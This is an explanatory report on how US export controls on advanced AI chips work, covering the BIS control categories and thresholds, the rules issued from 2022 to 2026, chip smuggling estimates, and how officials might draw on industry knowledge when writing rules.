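# How governments can use industry's knowledge when writing export rules for AI chips

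## What chip export rules control and how they are made

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Several governments restrict the sale of these chips abroad through export controls, which require a company to get the government's permission, called a licence, before it sends a listed item to certain places or people, or for certain uses. US controls matter most because they apply to most advanced chips, wherever they are made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. BIS deals with "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses.

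The main concern behind the US rules is China. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports BIS's view that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. To write a rule that addresses this concern, officials have to decide which chips count as advanced, how to measure them, and which companies must do the checking. Those companies have much of the knowledge officials need to make these decisions.

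### The companies a chip passes through

A chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, usually owns no factory. It sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit onto a silicon wafer, and each copy becomes a separate piece called a die. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data quickly. The foundry or a specialist packaging company then joins the die and memory into a finished part.

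Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount these parts in computers, often eight to a machine. They sell some machines directly to the buyer and others through distributors. The buyer is often a cloud operator such as Microsoft or Oracle, which fills data centres with servers and rents out their computing power. An AI developer such as Anthropic can therefore train a model on thousands of chips without owning any. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by designing chips, running a cloud and developing models.

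Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making a chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report also cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. A rule that applied only to goods leaving American ports would miss most of those crossings.

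### The reach of US rules over chips made abroad

US law claims authority even over goods that never enter the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the bureau (BIS) has jurisdiction over every item inside the United States, including items in transit, and over every US-made item wherever it is. It also has jurisdiction over foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, for most destinations. The threshold is 10 per cent for a small group of countries, and for some sensitive goods any amount is enough.

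The foreign direct product rule is the more important provision for AI chips. It covers certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, and certain goods from a foreign plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology. Advanced foundries depend on American software and tools, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need a US licence to go to China even if it has no American parts. No US ally has a meaningful equivalent, according to CSIS. Allies can put items on their own national lists, as the Netherlands did in June 2023 for chipmaking equipment. They also maintain a shared list through the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, but all members must agree to add an item, which can take up to three years.

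Whether an item under a government's jurisdiction needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### The item list and its two measurements

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of item a code. Category 3A090 covers chips and has three parts: 3A090.a for the most powerful processors, 3A090.b for a tier below them, and 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory, which BIS began controlling in December 2024. Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain the listed processors, so a company cannot avoid the rule by shipping the chip inside a server. Category 3A090 applies regardless of a chip's trade name and includes graphics processors, tensor processors, reprogrammable chips and custom-built chips.

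What matters first is speed. The text of 3A090, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has this formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and it makes up most of the work in training and running a model. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A datasheet figure that already counts both is not doubled. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long,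 and multiplying by bit length keeps the use of shorter numbers from inflating the score.

The second measurement relates speed to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ relevant area of the chip in square millimetres

The relevant area is roughly the silicon that carries the chip's advanced logic circuits. BIS added this test in 2023, after Nvidia redesigned products to stay within the first limits.

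| Entry | A chip falls under it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

A hypothetical chip that performs 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 100 × 16, or 3,200, which is below the 4,800 threshold. If its relevant area is 500 square millimetres, its performance density is 6.4, and it still falls under 3A090.a. If the area is 800 square millimetres, the density drops to 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b instead.

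Coverage also depends on the market a chip is intended for. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both entries if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The imaginary chip would therefore fall outside them if it were designed and marketed only for gaming computers.

Outsiders cannot always run these tests, because they may lack figures that the chip's maker knows. When researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compiled a table of chips from datasheets and news articles, they could not find the die area of some products and so could not calculate their density.

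### Destinations, users, uses and licences

BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for chips is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. High-bandwidth memory needs a licence only when it is exported to these places, while the two processor entries apply to a wider set of destinations.

An export can also need a licence because of who the customer is. The Entity List is BIS's public list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on it. Since 17 November 2023, supplying advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau has also required a licence, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere, such as a Beijing firm's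 subsidiary in Dubai. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its end-user restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but then suspended it. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

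End-use controls restrict exports according to how the items will be used. According to CSIS, US end-use controls dealt with weapons of mass destruction before 2022. The October 2022 rule extended them to items for supercomputers and advanced chip production in China. It also restricted how Americans may support that chip production, even when the goods involved are not controlled.

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, and if the departments disagree, the dispute can be escalated through several committees. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy in the rule. Under a "presumption of denial", refusal is expected unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overturn it, whereas case-by-case review has no expected answer. Some exports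 qualify for an exception instead. For certain less powerful chips, a company can notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it may ship without a licence. BIS had received 66 such notifications by the time of GAO's 2024 review.

### How a rule becomes law

BIS gets these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises controls on exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. The act leaves the technical content of those controls to the agency.

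GAO traced how BIS made the first chip rules. Officials began work in spring 2022, using public comments from 2018 about emerging technologies and information that the National Security Council, the President's security staff, had supplied in January 2022. They got technical help from the Energy Department and talked to experts in companies and on an advisory committee. BIS wrote the draft, and the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the White House, circulated it to the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. After that review, BIS released the text, which was published some days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

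The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule, give the public a chance to comment, and leave some time before the final rule takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export rules from all three requirements. BIS has also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act's own exemption for military and foreign affairs. As a result of being exempt, BIS does not have to prepare the usual analysis of a rule's effects on small businesses.

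Most of the major chip rules have been interim final rules, which take effect at or soon after publication, and BIS takes public comments afterwards. BIS told GAO that it used this form partly to prevent stockpiling, since buyers who read a proposed rule have months to order chips before it takes effect. The worry is reasonable, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model, released in May 2024, on Nvidia A100 chips that it had stockpiled before the October 2022 controls, according to CSIS. A formal proposal would have given DeepSeek and others more time to buy.

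Stockpiling cannot justify every use of the exemption, though. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on certain sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Buyers had no reason to stockpile chips before a rule that would make them easier to get, yet BIS issued it as a final rule that took effect on publication, without a comment period. ECRA allows officials to skip consultation but does not require them to. In January 2025, for example, BIS gave companies 120 days to comment on its most ambitious chip rule before they had to comply.

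### The main rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022: BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Publication followed on 13 October.

- 17 October 2023: BIS released two revisions, which it published on 25 October. The one on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the technical limits and covered more destinations.

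- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips and for the weights, or learned numerical parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

- 13 May 2025: two days before that deadline, after a change of president and amid protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

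- 15 January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's US sales.

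- 19 November 2026: BIS published an interim final rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary and the exporter meets reporting conditions. Data centres that already served the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as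 those used by online shops, is exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined performance of 2,500 chips exactly at the 4,800 TPP threshold.

The rule closes a gap that BIS had left open. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a third country. Tang and Tran (2026) argued in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that by early 2026 rented computing had become powerful enough to support frontier AI development.

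The drafting was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS, which has technical staff and industry contacts, wrote the earlier chip rules itself, while those two bodies reviewed drafts or supplied information. The new rule already binds companies, which have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

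## Finding out who knows what about frontier chips

The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on who rents the computers in a data centre. The exporter that must apply for a licence is often a server maker or distributor that never deals with those tenants. The data centre's operator does, but it may take on new tenants after the sale, and Morrison Foerster points out that the rule still applies then. The rule also treats sites that share work over a network as one, so an exporter may need to know about tenants in several places.

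Officials who write export rules for AI chips need current, accurate knowledge of what chips exist, what they can do, where they are, who uses them and what is coming next. No single company or agency has all of this knowledge. An official can start by splitting it into eight questions and working out who could answer each one.

| Question | Who holds the answer | How fresh and complete it is | What the US government sees without asking |
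|---|---|---|---|
| What will the next chips do? | Designers, in their product roadmaps | Current, but each designer knows only its own plans | Public announcements; details in licence applications and notifications |
| Which features matter for training and for running models? | AI developers and cloud operators | Current, but specific to each company's models | Published papers and test results |
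| How many chips do factories make? | Foundries, packaging companies and memory makers, in their order books | Current, but each company sees only its own step | Company filings, mostly in dollars and not in chips |
| Who bought them? | Designers for direct sales; server makers and distributors for the rest | Good at the first sale, worse after each resale | Licence applications, where a sale needs a licence |
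| Where are they now? | Whoever has the machines | Often unknown to the designer | Records of goods leaving the United States; incomplete records elsewhere |
| Who uses them remotely? | Cloud operators | Current for account holders, less reliable for anyone behind them | Licence applications under the November 2026 rule |
| What can Chinese chipmakers produce? | The chipmakers and the Chinese government; foreign suppliers know what they sold them | Partial and often late for anyone outside China | Intelligence and trade data |
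| What do foreign militaries and intelligence services want? | Those services; in part, US and allied intelligence agencies | Fragmentary | Intelligence reports, which may not reach BIS |

Even Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, can answer only some of the questions on this list. It knows its roadmap and its direct customers, but must rely on other companies for much of the rest.

### What chips can do and how many there are

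Designers know the most about future chips because they choose the specifications long before they sell them. Published information reaches officials late, and financial filings come later still. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, noted that Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips. Nvidia had counted no Rubin sales in its latest reported quarter, which ended in July, so anyone relying on its accounts would have concluded that the chips were not yet on the market.

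Specifications alone do not show which features of a chip matter most. The companies that train and run models learn this by using the chips. A processor can be very fast at arithmetic and still spend much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The November 2026 findings in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest how large the difference can be. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An official who tracked only TPP, which leaves out memory and communication, would have missed much of this growth.

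AI developers could tell officials which hardware limits hold them back in practice, but they publish little about their machines. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* searched developers' model descriptions, code pages and papers for the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform in early May 2026. Among the notable developers, it found only one, China's Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have widely described DeepSeek as using Ascend too, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical reports. BIS can ask an American developer about its hardware, but it has no such access to DeepSeek.

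Foundries and memory makers have the best figures on production. Officials need those figures to apply the January 2026 policy on chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an applicant must show that its exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. To check this, officials need to know how many silicon wafers, how much high-bandwidth memory and how much advanced packaging the exported chips would use, and whether chips for American buyers need the same supplies. Nvidia knows what it has ordered but not what Google or AMD has ordered from the same factories. TSMC and the memory makers can each see several customers' orders, but only for their own part of production.

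Outsiders have tried to fill this gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input the leading designers consume. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used supply constraints to study the same question in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) and estimated that the policy could permit exports of up to one million chips. An official with access to the factories' order books could do the same calculation with far fewer assumptions.

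### Where chips go after the first sale

Most Nvidia chips reach their users through other companies. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Other server makers assembled or sold most of the rest. Some of their customers resell the machines, and after two or three sales Nvidia may have no record of who owns them.

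Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, found that US chip companies often do not know where their chips end up. They attribute this partly to the law. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew of the violation, although it has the power to. A company that investigates its customers thoroughly may therefore take on legal risk that a less thorough competitor avoids. Chip companies also have less experience with sensitive exports than companies such as defence contractors.

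The cases collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggest that the useful evidence is often far down the supply chain. US prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through an intermediary that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many machines. If so, a visit to its premises would have revealed more than Nvidia's sales records could. The allegations have not been proven in court, and the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China.

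Chip designers sometimes inspect their customers' equipment. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was installed properly. Epoch AI still includes those chips in its count of alleged smuggling. It also cites Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia counted at the company's sites.

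Often, no single company in the industry knows where the chips are. A distributor has the invoice, a freight company has the delivery address and a data centre has the serial numbers, but nobody is responsible for combining these records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with built-in location verification as one possible safeguard. Owners could use it to show that they still have their chips.

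### Who uses chips remotely

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

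This concentration makes part of the official's work easier. By questioning five companies, BIS could learn where most of the world's AI computing power is and who rents it. But it probably has a greater need to question brokers, distributors, front companies and smaller cloud businesses, because most known smuggling cases involve them, and there are many more of them.

Cloud operators know who holds each account and how much computing it uses. They may not know whether the holder is acting for someone else, such as a Chinese parent company behind a new firm in Singapore. Chip designers know less, although Nvidia has begun to impose conditions on its cloud partners. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in early November that Nvidia was holding these partners to a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. To enforce the quota, Nvidia needs customer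 information that only its partners have, and those partners lose business if they report too many Chinese customers.

AI developers know their own chip use exactly, but OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts the 2025 figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The conversion requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting, but OpenAI and its suppliers could look this up.

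### What governments know that companies do not

Government and industry each know things the other doesn't. BIS receives licence applications from competing companies, so it can notice when one buyer approaches several of them, while each supplier sees only its own part of the business. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed, most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed said that they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Orders that look ordinary to each distributor may therefore look suspicious to someone who can see all of the orders.

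BIS may also act on a suspicion long before the public hears of it. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary in the $2.5 billion case well before the indictment made the allegations public. In the meantime, other suppliers could not have learned of the problem from the indictment.

However, licence applications cover only sales that need a licence. Before the November 2026 rule, most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia did not need one, so BIS received no applications for them.

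An approved licence also does not mean that a shipment took place. Exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves, according to Matthew Borman, who held senior export-control posts there for more than 20 years. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* reports that he gave this figure in a public conversation, CSIS's *Export Controls to Secure U.S. Innovation featuring Matthew Borman* (2025). The figure covers all controlled goods, and chip exporters may behave differently. Even so, an official who added up approvals could badly overestimate how much had been exported.

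According to Borman, BIS lacked good information on actual exports under its licences until George W. Bush's second term. He called getting that information "a huge inflection point". The next one, he said, would be to "know what's leaving third countries and where is it going", because BIS still has only an incomplete view of those shipments. This is a large gap for AI chips, because a server can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia and then to a buyer in China without passing through American customs.

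Other governments have records of such shipments. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia that month, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Taiwanese trade figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The increase could reflect smuggling, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the Diffusion Rule took effect.

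Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can point to possible smuggling. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison cannot prove smuggling, because countries also classify and value goods differently, but it gives investigators a reason to look at individual shipments, where they may find false paperwork. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a consignment declared as ordinary computer parts and found 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

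Companies know least about what foreign militaries and intelligence services want. A sales office may learn that a Chinese university wants 500 chips, but it can't reliably find out whether a weapons programme will use them. Intelligence agencies have a better chance. BIS has limited means, because Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict its investigations inside China. Grunewald and Fist recommended that US intelligence leaders make export enforcement a top priority for collection and set up a joint analysis team with the Commerce Department. Their proposal implies that knowledge is scattered within the government too, so BIS officials may need to ask other agencies as well as companies.

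China's chip production is hard to measure from outside the country. Foreign companies know what equipment and memory they have sold to Chinese firms, but not how many working chips those firms have made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, though analysts disagree about Huawei's output. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

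### What outsiders can work out

Officials can get some information without relying on companies' answers. Independent laboratories can take a chip apart and measure the area of its die, which is needed to calculate performance density. Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Satellite images can therefore help officials estimate the maximum number of chips a site could run, but they cannot identify the tenants.

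Financial filings are the main basis for counts of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using the company's comments, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it estimates about $126 billion of revenue outside China by October 2025. That would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

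Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then made it possible to check the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. He had counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the comparable Blackwell figure was 3 million. Epoch AI's full model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 per cent too low. That is accurate enough to judge the size of a market, but not to tell whether a particular buyer's 10,000 chips have gone missing.

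The estimates are less certain for companies that disclose less. To count Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, and divides that by a chip price based on the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it uses other analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most estimates a 90 per cent confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the researchers have least confidence in their figures for Amazon.

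Epoch AI adds up different chips in "H100-equivalents", which it calculates by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Its estimate of who owns the world's supply put Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count because nobody reports the revenue. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. The researchers made two calculations:

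- **Diversion:** They added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled the total up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.

- **Resale:** They multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the estimated number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

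The diversion figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put this share at 25 per cent, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because there was no equivalent figure for chips. The combined interval is narrower than either separate interval partly because the researchers averaged the two sets of results, which drew on some of the same press reports. The range is therefore better treated as a reasoned judgement about a hidden market than as a measurement with a known error.

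Estimates of chip smuggling can change quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. In their 2025 paper, after journalists had uncovered several large operations, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

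*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Adding up the sources of supply gave 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Without the two having shared numbers beforehand, a colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The colleague acknowledged that the demand estimate involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

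A newer claim is larger but harder to compare with Epoch AI's estimate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags*, a 4 December article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that their data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At the ratio Epoch AI found for OpenAI's computers, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, since the mix of chips may differ and a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. The SemiAnalysis figure also appeared almost a year after the end of the period Epoch AI covered.

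Public data on whole computer systems are even sparser. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Government economists use such data anyway. In February 2026, Federal Reserve staff compared countries' computing capacity using Epoch AI's records, which ran to July 2025, and cautioned that the Chinese figures were a lower bound (Federal Reserve, 2026).

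## Deciding how far to involve companies

Officials can use outside estimates to work out roughly how many chips are in China, but they have to learn from companies what Nvidia will build in two years and whether a proposed test would work on a production line. They then have to decide how much influence those companies should have over the rule.

### Four degrees of involvement

The most limited option is for officials to ask a company specific factual questions, such as how long a foundry takes to fill an order, and then write the rule themselves. BIS partly did this in 2022, when it talked to company experts before drafting the first chip controls.

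Officials can also publish a text and invite comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this when a chip rule is already in force or soon will be, so companies are responding to choices officials have already made. Comments can still lead to changes. In January 2025, BIS added due-diligence procedures for advanced chips "in response to requests from the public".

Joint rule-writing starts earlier, before the rule's content is settled. Engineers from a chip designer might work through several possible speed measurements with officials to see which current and planned products each one would cover. The officials still sign the rule, but the companies have helped choose its terms.

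Finally, the government can leave the standard to industry, though a company's standard can differ greatly from the government's. Nvidia, for example, reportedly requires 51 per cent of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. A partner whose only data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a TPP of 4,800, would meet that quota if it rented 40 per cent of them to Chinese companies. But those 4,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 19.2 million, well above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

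### Decisions that stay with the government

However closely it involves companies, the government has to decide how much risk to accept, how much trade to give up to reduce it, which countries to trust and whom to punish. Companies don't have the intelligence reports relevant to some of these decisions. They also don't bear all the consequences of a mistake. For example, a seller keeps the revenue from a chip even if it helps a foreign military design a weapon that endangers the public.

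Many questions about export rules have a factual part and a political part. Chip designers can tell officials which of their products would exceed a TPP of 4,800 and what it would cost them to stay below it. Whether Chinese companies should have those products is a political question. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, testimony to a House committee, Pottinger (2026), who defends the controls, compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China with selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. The comparison is contestable, because the H200 is a commercial product with many civilian uses. But it illustrates the two roles well, since the engineers would know best how quiet the submarines were but would not be allowed to decide whether to sell the propulsion systems.

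Critics of the controls also leave the security decision to the government, but they want companies to be able to rely on it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that the government should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* objects that the government restricted Nvidia's H20 even though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the published limits. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. On this view, officials should set the limit and let companies decide what to build within it. Officials can't promise that a limit will never change, because a compliant chip may turn out to defeat the limit's purpose. But they could tell companies what that purpose is, so that designers can judge which products are likely to prompt a revision.

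The government also has more than one decision-maker. Lawfare describes a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and allow time for review before approving certain chip exports to adversaries. A company that fails to persuade BIS can therefore try Congress or the White House, so officials shouldn't assume that the companies they involve in writing a rule will accept the result.

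### What different companies want

Companies make money from chips in different ways, so a tighter rule can help one and hurt another.

| Company or group | What it could gain from tighter rules | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Little, beyond protection from scandal over diverted chips | Sales in China and to foreign data centres; programmers who switch to Chinese chips |
| Other chipmakers | Some protection from Chinese competitors if the rules also limit chipmaking tools | Foreign customers who come to see American supply as unreliable |
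| Large US cloud companies | More chips for their own use; weaker foreign rivals | Chinese tenants; freedom to move chips between their own sites |
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese rivals; fewer competing buyers for scarce chips | Little direct revenue, since it does not sell chips |
| OpenAI | The same advantages as Anthropic | Goodwill at Nvidia, which is both its supplier and an investor |

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for looser rules mostly in public appearances. At the Computex trade show, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the whole market would be worth perhaps $50 billion the following year (transcript in Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). He also wanted China's AI researchers to keep building on Nvidia's technology, because software developers prefer to write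 for the most widely used chips. If Nvidia couldn't sell its chips there, it would therefore lose support from developers as well as revenue.

Nvidia's behaviour changed after Huang resigned in November 2026. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the company said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, although the government had allowed some sales to China. Nvidia still had the same commercial reasons to want Chinese customers. An official who relied on the company's position from a month earlier would have misjudged what it was willing to do.

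The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, accepts the need for controls but has opposed several of the main proposals. In comments to BIS in March 2025, it said that the rules had caused many buyers of American computing chips to switch to foreign suppliers, and asked the bureau to review how far customers were designing American technology out of their products. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025) adds that the industry gets 70 per cent of its revenue from customers overseas. That explains the association's concern, but it doesn't show how many of those customers have left because of the rules.

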